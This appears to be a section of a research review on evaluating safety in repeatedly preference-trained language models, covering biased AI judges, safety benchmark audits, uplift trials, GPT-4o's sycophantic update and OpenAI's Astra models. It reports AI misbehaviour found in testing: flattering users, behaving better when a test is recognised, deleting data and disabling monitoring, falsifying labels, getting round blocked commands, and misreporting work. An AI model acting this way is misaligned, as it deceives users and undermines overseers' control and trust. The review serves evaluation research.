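Combining several judges may only partly solve the problem if the labelling judge is one of them. If it sits on a panel with two unrelated judges, ρ is 1/3, and the panel in the first example would report about 4.7 instead of 10. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a panel of this kind in their work on the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that improves its own graders along with its answers. The system's proof-writer appeared to beat a design by human engineers when the system's own grader was on the panel. Without that grader, the system scored 4.03 and the human design 4.08.

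Adding more judges removes biases particular to one judge, but not biases that most judges share. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges differed widely in how they rated their own answers on Arena-Hard. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges' average, and GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. The paper's method pulls each judge's ratings towards the consensus, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81 on a separate set of 100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the consensus will have it too and the method may reinforce it.

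Judges from different companies make some of the same mistakes. In the GSM8K experiment, judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the wrong answers that the policy had learned to write. The policy had never trained against these judges, so it had apparently found errors that convince language models in general.

The same could happen with refusals. If several judges have all learned from safety training that a refusal is the safe choice, they will agree that a model refusing every question about locks has become safer. They could also agree by declining to score the same harmful answers, as Claude did in the Manacá project. The judges' overall agreement wouldn't reveal either problem. A better check is to count how often they accept the same answers that a person or an exact test has found to be wrong.

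### How often researchers test independently

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also examined how researchers test systems meant to improve themselves. They searched for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and found 114 studies with a working system and an experiment, 90 of which used the term for their own system. The figures below refer to those 90.

- 60% tested the system on tasks that had played no part in selecting it.
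- 22% repeated the whole improvement process at least twice and tested each result.
- 11% reported both the internal score and an outside score for the same rounds, which is the comparison that would reveal drift.
- 38% used the system's own judgement or another AI judge to guide the improvement.

Independent grading was easiest where answers could be checked. Of the 65 studies in such areas, 57 relied only on program execution, simulators or known correct answers. Of the other 25 studies, which involved open-ended work, only one used human raters alone, 4 used a judge from another model family, 15 mixed several kinds of grader and 5 had no test beyond the development tasks. Fourteen systems changed their own evaluator, and for 8 of them the paper reported no fixed outside reference.

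The true figures are probably lower. An AI assistant coded most of the studies. In a random sample, it recorded 66% as having tests independent of selection, but the final figure after human checking was 41%. Among the studies in that sample that called their own system self-improving, human checking found that 45% had independent tasks and 14% had repeated runs.

Many of these systems revise prompts or tools and never train on preference pairs, so the percentages don't estimate how often developers who use repeated DPO test independently. The audit also recorded what kind of grader each study used, but not whether the grader's errors were independent of the training signal. It puts judges from another model family in a separate category, even though the GSM8K experiment showed that such judges can accept the same mistakes.

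## Audits of what safety benchmarks measure

Safety benchmarks measure how a model answers a fixed set of prompts, and researchers rarely have evidence of how closely those answers track harm to people. Trials that compare what people achieve with and without a model come closer to measuring harm, but they are slow and need many participants. Audits published in 2026 found that safety benchmarks can rank the same models differently, and that a single score can combine several tendencies. These audits compare models from many developers rather than successive rounds of one model, so only some of their findings apply to repeated DPO.

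### From a score to harm

An attack success rate covers only the first links of a chain, which are a test prompt, the model's answer and a judge's verdict. For harm to follow, someone has to make a similar request in real life, get an answer that works, act on it, and do damage that they couldn't have done otherwise. (The chain can also break at the start, if the model recognises a test and behaves differently.)

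The harm to expect in a year is roughly

$$\text{expected harm}=\sum_k N_k\,a_k\,u_k\,s_k$$

Let $N_k$ be the number of times people make requests of kind $k$, $a_k$ the share of them that the model fulfils, $u_k$ the chance that a fulfilled request leads to a harmful act that would not otherwise have happened, and $s_k$ the damage that act does. A benchmark estimates only $a_k$, and only for its own prompts. Averaging over those prompts weights each kind of harm by how many prompts the designers happened to write for it.

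In a hypothetical example, a benchmark has 180 prompts about minor harms and 20 about severe ones. Real requests occur in the same proportions, $u_k$ is the same for both kinds, and a severe act does 100 times as much damage as a minor one.

| | Minor | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Fulfilled before training | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Fulfilled after training | 6 | 4 | 10 |
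| Relative harm before training | 36 | 400 | 436 |
| Relative harm after training | 6 | 400 | 406 |

The attack success rate falls from 20% to 5%, but expected harm falls by only 7%. Training could easily produce this pattern if most of the preference pairs concern minor harms.

Real harmful requests may also differ from the test prompts. Suppose that a tenth of them are as blunt as the test prompts, while the rest come up in the middle of longer, ordinary-looking conversations. Training cuts the share of blunt requests that the model fulfils from 20% to 5%, but the share for the others stays at 30%. The rate measured by the benchmark again falls by three quarters, while the share of all real harmful requests that the model fulfils falls from 29% to 27.5%.

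### Scores without an anchor

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% used pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. About two thirds tested only single exchanges. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indications of a trend.

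The more basic problem is that safety scores are usually uncalibrated. Thermometer readings are comparable because fixed points, such as the freezing point of water, set the scale. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve people's exposure to harm, because the relationship between the two is unknown. They found few attempts to establish such a relationship. One exception is MEDFAIR, a medical benchmark that links fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance.

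One suggested correction is to multiply a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate and toxicity, so it failed about twice as often on hate and toxicity. Such requests were also nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the estimated number of failures per query is about six times higher. The correction still assumes that the model fails as often on real requests as on test requests.

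Yu and colleagues also estimate the financial cost of one kind of safety failure. On HarmBench, a set of harmful test requests, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted text in 0.6% of cases. They assume that a platform receives 3.6 million queries a year and that 1% of these are relevant attempts, which gives about 216 failures. If 0.2% of the failures lead to legal action at an average cost of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year. They present this as an order-of-magnitude illustration. The 1% covers jailbreak attempts on any subject, so it probably overstates the number that concern copyright. Legal liability is also easier to price than most of the harms that safety training is meant to prevent.

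A model's number of users can affect its estimated harm more than its failure rate does. In another illustration, Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Yu and colleagues assumed that many more teenagers use ChatGPT. They estimated exposure from this assumed usage and did not observe clinical outcomes.

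### Safetywashing

An older criticism is that many safety scores would improve even if developers did nothing about safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. They compared safety scores with general ability across 26 chat models to find out which benchmarks make this possible.

They first collected each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of these results that varied most between models. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and became the model's capability score. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with the safety scores turned so that higher always meant safer.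 Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| HarmBench, human-written attacks | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| HarmBench, attacks written by an AI | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 |
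| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore varied between models in much the same way as scores on an ordinary capability benchmark.

How strongly a calibration score correlates with accuracy can depend on the metric. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because its formula adds a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A measure of calibration error alone, computed on the same questions, had a correlation of 0.20.

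Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. That fraction depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Their set included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers had used in work on supervising advanced models, and few people would take a high GPQA score as evidence of safety. More capable models may also be safer in some respects, so a high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing.

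The claim doesn't cover attack success rates. On the three HarmBench attacks the researchers tried, more capable models were somewhat less resistant, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. The claim also concerns differences between models, some many times larger than others. A model's knowledge usually changes little from one round of DPO to the next, so growing capability is unlikely to explain a large fall in its attack success rate. The criticism applies more directly to the conversation benchmarks that many of the DPO experiments used.

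### Four tests of agents

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more recently in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using benchmarks for agents, which are models that take actions with tools. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. The researchers ran these benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers the other three benchmarks and the 18 models that completed all three.

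R-Judge's main score turned out to reward a model that makes no distinctions. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct (precision). If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, which gives

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

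Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.70. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe records and on unsafe records, would give a model that always answers "unsafe" 0.5, the same as random guessing.

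The benchmarks also ranked the models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm and last at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent tries and fails, so a weak model can score well because it can't complete the tasks. This may partly explain Llama's high rank, but the score alone doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or failed at them.

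Correlations from small samples of models were misleading. Across all 18 models, the correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge's score for recognising safe records was 0.02. Across the first seven, it was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and judging harmless ones correctly. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many studies of DPO compare fewer than seven models.

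Wang and colleagues used partial correlations to see what the safety scores add beyond capability. They ranked the models on a safety score, on two knowledge tests (MMLU and GPQA) and on a separate outcome, which was success at customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, or resistance to jailbreaks. They then removed the part of the safety and outcome rankings that the knowledge ranking could predict and correlated what remained.

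| | Task success | No blackmail or leaks | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests (ordinary correlation) | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, share of safe records recognised | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The results partly confirm the safetywashing claim. R-Judge's balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores, so recognising danger in a written record seems to depend a good deal on general knowledge. But the share of safe records correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. Whether a benchmark looks like a capability test can therefore depend on which of its metrics one reports.

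The results also limit the claim. More knowledgeable models did better at ordinary tasks but were no more resistant to jailbreaks and, if anything, were more likely to blackmail. AgentHarm's link with jailbreak resistance remained strong after the adjustment, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this link is evidence that they agree with each other but provides little evidence about safety in general.

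The other partial correlations are too uncertain to interpret. For task success, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. When they measured knowledge and the two safety outcomes on more models, about 40 in all, the correlation with blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16 and the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose to 0.34. They planned the later stages after seeing earlier results and call the whole analysis exploratory. They adjusted only for knowledge, not for skill at planning and using tools, and none of their outcomes measures harm from deployed agents.

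### Whether harmful refusal is one thing

People often read a high HarmBench score as a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether this supposed tendency, which they call harmful refusal, is a single construct, meaning one underlying attribute that determines which requests a model refuses. They used the published results of 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard. The models passed 67% of HarmBench items on average. They passed between 92% and 94% on three other HELM Safety datasets that contain harmful requests, which left too little variation to analyse in those three.

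The analysis covers 398 HarmBench items. About half are direct requests, a quarter place the request in a longer context, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. Two AI judges had scored every answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks.

If harmful refusal is one construct, a single number per model should predict its passes and failures well. A standard model from educational testing expresses this as

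$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes item } j)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's tendency to refuse, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The alternative gives each model three numbers, one each for direct, contextual and copyright requests. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted both versions to the rest and compared their predictions, then repeated this with four other random splits.

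Using three numbers predicted the hidden results better than using one every time. The best version with one number gave those results a typical probability of 72%, compared with 77% for the version with three. Models' tendencies on direct and contextual requests were closely correlated (0.79), but their tendency on copyright requests was less correlated with the other two (0.45 and 0.60). Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with recognising danger.

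The evidence that direct and contextual requests need separate numbers is weaker. Without the copyright items, the two-number model still beat the one-number model in all five splits, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. This one-number model was also the type that had done worst among the one-number models on the full set. The researchers chose it because it differs from the two-number model only in the number of dimensions, but a better-fitting one-number model might have done as well as the two-number model.

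Their other test compared developers. If one tendency determines the results, two models with the same level of it should have the same chance of passing any item, whoever built them. But if one company's models are better at refusing to reproduce song lyrics and another's are better at refusing to help with hacking, two models with the same total score would differ on both kinds of item.

When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on their overall tendency, the two groups differed on 13 items by more than chance would explain. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item still differed by that much. This is consistent with the overall score mixing different tendencies, but doesn't prove it, because the separate scores come from the same items and can hide real differences between the companies. One judge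 was an OpenAI model, so its leniency towards related models could also have contributed to the differences.

In repeated DPO, a rising total score can mislead because the gain may come from one kind of request. A model that passes 267 of the 398 items, the average in this audit, scores 67%. If the next round teaches it to refuse 40 more copyright requests and changes nothing else, its score rises to 77%, even though it is no less likely to help with a dangerous request. Reporting a separate score for each kind of request would reveal this without any extra testing. Stewart and colleagues recommend these narrower scores, and caution that their results apply only to this group of models and this way of scoring.

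### What benchmark developers see

People who build safety benchmarks often don't know whether anyone uses them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers hoped others would use their benchmarks to measure progress, compare models or hold companies to account, but they had little feedback on whether anyone did. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, and still wasn't sure whether any model developer had adopted it.

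Those in industry relied on internal tests, attacks by hired testers, user logs and complaints for their own safety evaluations, rather than on published benchmarks. These sources change as the product and its users change. One described published safety scores as part of companies' public relations and said a bad result had no clear consequence. Another worried that the scores give developers a false sense of safety.

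Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that any public prompt would soon end up in training data, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The others had not revised theirs since publication and had no plans to, mainly because of the cost and the lack of reward. Five people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the field. But their accounts suggest that calibration is so rare partly because the people who write public benchmarks seldom see the companies' records of what users do with a model.

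### Trials of what people can do

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model compared with what they could do using ordinary tools such as a search engine. It covers a later part of the chain than an attack success rate, because it includes whether people can use the answers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful uplift as the ratio

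$$U=\frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

If 5% of people complete a task without the model and 10% complete it with the model, U is 2. If nobody can complete it without the model and some can with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that deserves the closest scrutiny. The ratio doesn't show the absolute rates, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% also gives a U of 2.

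They recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-only result helps show whether people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. They also recommend sample sizes that give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon or commit a crime, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. Success on these tasks may not predict success on the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks along common dimensions and first checking whether results on one safe task predict results on similar safe tasks. This would reduce the extrapolation needed to reach the dangerous task, but nobody could test that final extrapolation directly.

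Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks whose skills could also be misused. One group of 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group a participant belonged to. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three central tasks.

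Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial's main result is therefore not statistically significant, but it is compatible with AI models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

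To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also tended to get further, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 as an example of a worrying effect, but the trial results suggest that an average effect that large is unlikely for these models and tasks.

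The gap between this result and the models' strong scores on biology benchmarks may be due to the users. Experts usually write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants with AI access found it less helpful as the weeks went by, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Using the AI models more did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could test this.

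The trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so completing every task would not have shown that a participant could do such work independently. It tested mid-2025 models with their safety classifiers switched off, so it doesn't estimate how much safeguards reduce uplift. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

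Running such a trial after each round of DPO, to compare people who use the old model with people who use the new one, is possible in principle but impractical because it needs so many participants. If 5% of participants succeed with one version and 10% with the other, the usual formula gives about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For most rounds, developers will have to rely on cheaper evaluations.

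### Catching regressions between rounds

A fixed set of prompts takes little time to run and can be surprisingly sensitive when the same prompts test both versions of a model. Suppose a model fulfils 40 of 400 harmful requests after one round and 50 after the next. Treated as two independent samples, 10% and 12.5% differ by little more than one standard error, which could easily be noise. Now suppose a comparison prompt by prompt shows that the new model fulfils 12 requests that the old one refused and refuses only 2 that the old one fulfilled. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The developer has good reason to look at the 12 new failures before starting another round. (Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so it's worth repeating the test first.)

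In this setting, a bad benchmark result is more informative than a good one. Training may improve the score without reducing harm, for the reasons already described, but it has no comparable tendency to make the model look worse than it is. The saturated datasets in HELM Safety are therefore still useful. They no longer separate the models on the leaderboard, but a drop in the pass rate from 93% to 80% would be a clear warning.

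Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of benchmarks, which is to predict uplift from their scores. They would fit a regression to data from several older models that have had uplift trials, use it to estimate the uplift of each new version, and reserve human trials for spot checks and versions with a worrying estimate. There are still too few comparable trials to do this. Repeated training could also make the predictions unreliable, because a round of DPO that targets one of the benchmarks may change its score without changing what people can do with the model, and the earlier relationship between scores and uplift would no longer hold.

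Regression tests are weakest at detecting rare and severe failures. A model that fulfils none of 20 severe requests could still have a true failure rate of about 14%, and after 300 requests with no failures the rate could still be 1%. Developers who want early warning of the worst outcomes therefore need to test a much larger proportion of severe requests than occurs in ordinary use, and report those results separately. The test also needs to include harmless requests to detect over-refusal.

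## Observations of deployed and pre-release systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, even though automated tests and a trial with real users had looked good. In September 2026, internal tests led the company to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Testing before release seems to work best for faults that developers already measure. Even then, recent models often recognise tests, so a good score may not predict how they behave in use. OpenAI trains these models with reinforcement learning, so these cases are only indirect evidence about repeated DPO.

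### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Developers fine-tune a model on example answers, then use reinforcement learning with reward signals that include correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. They test many small changes separately before combining them into one model.

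The April update to GPT-4o combined changes in how training used feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example of how this could happen, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If one change gives user ratings 15% of the total weight, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.56. If three such changes give them 45%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. Testing each change separately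 would not reveal this reversal.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which used fixed datasets to check skills and chat behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, people seemed to like the new version. In hands-on testing, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

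None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A model that refused every harmful request could still praise a user's reckless business plan.

OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear from early usage, user feedback and internal signals. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

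OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier in the same week as that second account, gave a simpler explanation. The company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, but users would have had time to find out whether the advice was good before judging it.

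### How well over-optimisation explains it

Parts of the case fit over-optimisation well. OpenAI added user approval to the training reward, users in the trial seemed to approve, and the company then withdrew the model because it judged its behaviour too poor. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training and evaluation shared a signal. Evaluating a model with an AI judge that shares the quirks of the judge that labelled the training data has the same weakness.

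The causal explanation remains OpenAI's interpretation. The company calls it an early assessment and describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. Neither account compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. OpenAI also reports that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect.

The accounts also don't include scores from successive stages of training, so we can't tell whether the model first improved and then got worse. Because the update changed the reward, training may have favoured flattery from the first step. In that case, the main mistake was the choice of proxy, and stopping earlier would only have limited the damage.

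A similar preference among users could do a lot of harm in repeated DPO. Suppose they choose a flattering answer over a frank one 55% of the time, and the model starts out writing one flattering answer for every 20 frank ones. At β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of flattery by

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/0.1}\approx 7.4$$

in each round, if the latest model becomes the reference every time. The share of flattering answers rises from 5% to 27%, then 73% and then 95%. If users then compared the third-round model with the original, they would prefer it only about 54.5% of the time, assuming they chose at random between two answers of the same type. That would look like a modest improvement in an A/B test, although the model had gone from rarely flattering people to nearly always doing so.

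This calculation assumes that users keep preferring flattery however extreme it becomes, which Roe and colleagues questioned in their continual DPO experiments. The reaction to the GPT-4o update suggests that many users stop preferring flattery when it becomes extreme, but that reaction came after OpenAI had released the update.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, gives rates from two kinds of test.

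In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had both GPT-6 Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new ending while an AI system simulated the tools. In the other test, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception and sabotage, used six artificial environments.

| Setting | Model | Runs with expressed awareness |
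|---|---|---|
| Original Codex tasks | Several models | 0.76% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

Astra expressed more awareness than the older model in each like-for-like comparison. Rates from the two kinds of test aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the detection method may too. The original tasks still had a rate of 0.76%, so either the detection method has false positives or models sometimes mistake real work for a test.

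Awareness matters because a model may behave better when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises a share $a$ of test runs, misbehaves at a rate $m_1$ in those and at a rate $m_0$ in the others, then

$$\text{measured rate}=a\,m_1+(1-a)\,m_0$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 4% of the time when it doesn't. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 10% to 50% over several rounds of training, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 3.6% to 2%, but the rate in ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, stays at 4%.

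Preference training could encourage this difference. If the prompts in the training pairs resemble safety tests, a model can satisfy the labeller by behaving well only on prompts of that kind. Its DPO loss would be nearly the same as that of a model that behaves well on all prompts, since the loss depends only on answers to the training prompts. This mechanism is plausible, but the measurements here don't test it. The nearest evidence comes from Astra's reinforcement learning, where OpenAI saw slightly more reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring, though the size of the increase varied between datasets.

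The replayed tasks show how much awareness can complicate a comparison. OpenAI's monitor found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, including deleting cloud data without permission and disabling monitoring. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra expressed awareness in about 5,200 runs, and if it had held back from serious misbehaviour in only 39 of them, that would account for the whole difference.

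OpenAI checked whether awareness of being evaluated explained the improvement by excluding tasks where either model expressed such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol, so expressed awareness is an unlikely explanation. The check can't rule out awareness that the model didn't write down, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

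The replays were fairly realistic. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the original run from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI considers this figure more informative than the 0.76% rate, because several models had produced the original runs. Reasoning about grading or monitoring was about as common in the replays as in real use.

In Apollo's tests, the models differed much more. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model expressed awareness so often and testing lasted only three days.

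OpenAI built two of its evaluations after Astra had finished training, so training could not have targeted them. In one, a second model had blocked an unsafe command. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the models met barriers such as access errors. Sol looked for a way round them in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. These results are good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the training tasks, but a model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test is new to it.

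A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the results overstate the risk to real systems. The institute doesn't find this reassuring, because models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

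### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it had shelved the model after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

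Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. An evaluation that rewarded only finished tasks might have favoured the new model. The trade-off resembles the conflict between helpfulness and safety in Plaut's experiments with DPO, but the press accounts don't establish which part of training caused the problem.

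OpenAI was already testing for the kinds of faults found in GPT-6.1, whereas it had not been testing for sycophancy in the GPT-4o case. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published earlier that month, includes tests for ignoring restrictions and for false reports about coding work. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. The decision on GPT-6.1 is consistent with that promise, though recent security incidents had also put the company under pressure.

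When models can recognise tests, a failed test is often easier to interpret than a passed one. If recognising a test usually makes a model behave better, GPT-6.1 failed despite that advantage. A failure is harder to interpret if the model took risks because it thought nothing in the test was real. The press accounts give no failure rates or thresholds, so the decision shows that OpenAI was willing to stop a release, but not how sensitive its tests are.

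OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If it uses the same tests to decide when to stop training, an unsafe version could eventually pass by luck. For example, if an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each time, the chance of at least one pass in four independent attempts is about 34%. Real versions are related, so this figure is only illustrative.

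GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and only recently resumed it, after cutting off the models' internet access. The pause followed a separate incident in which another model in training reached a public chatbot.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, it doesn't show how much OpenAI had fixed since the cancelled GPT-6.1.

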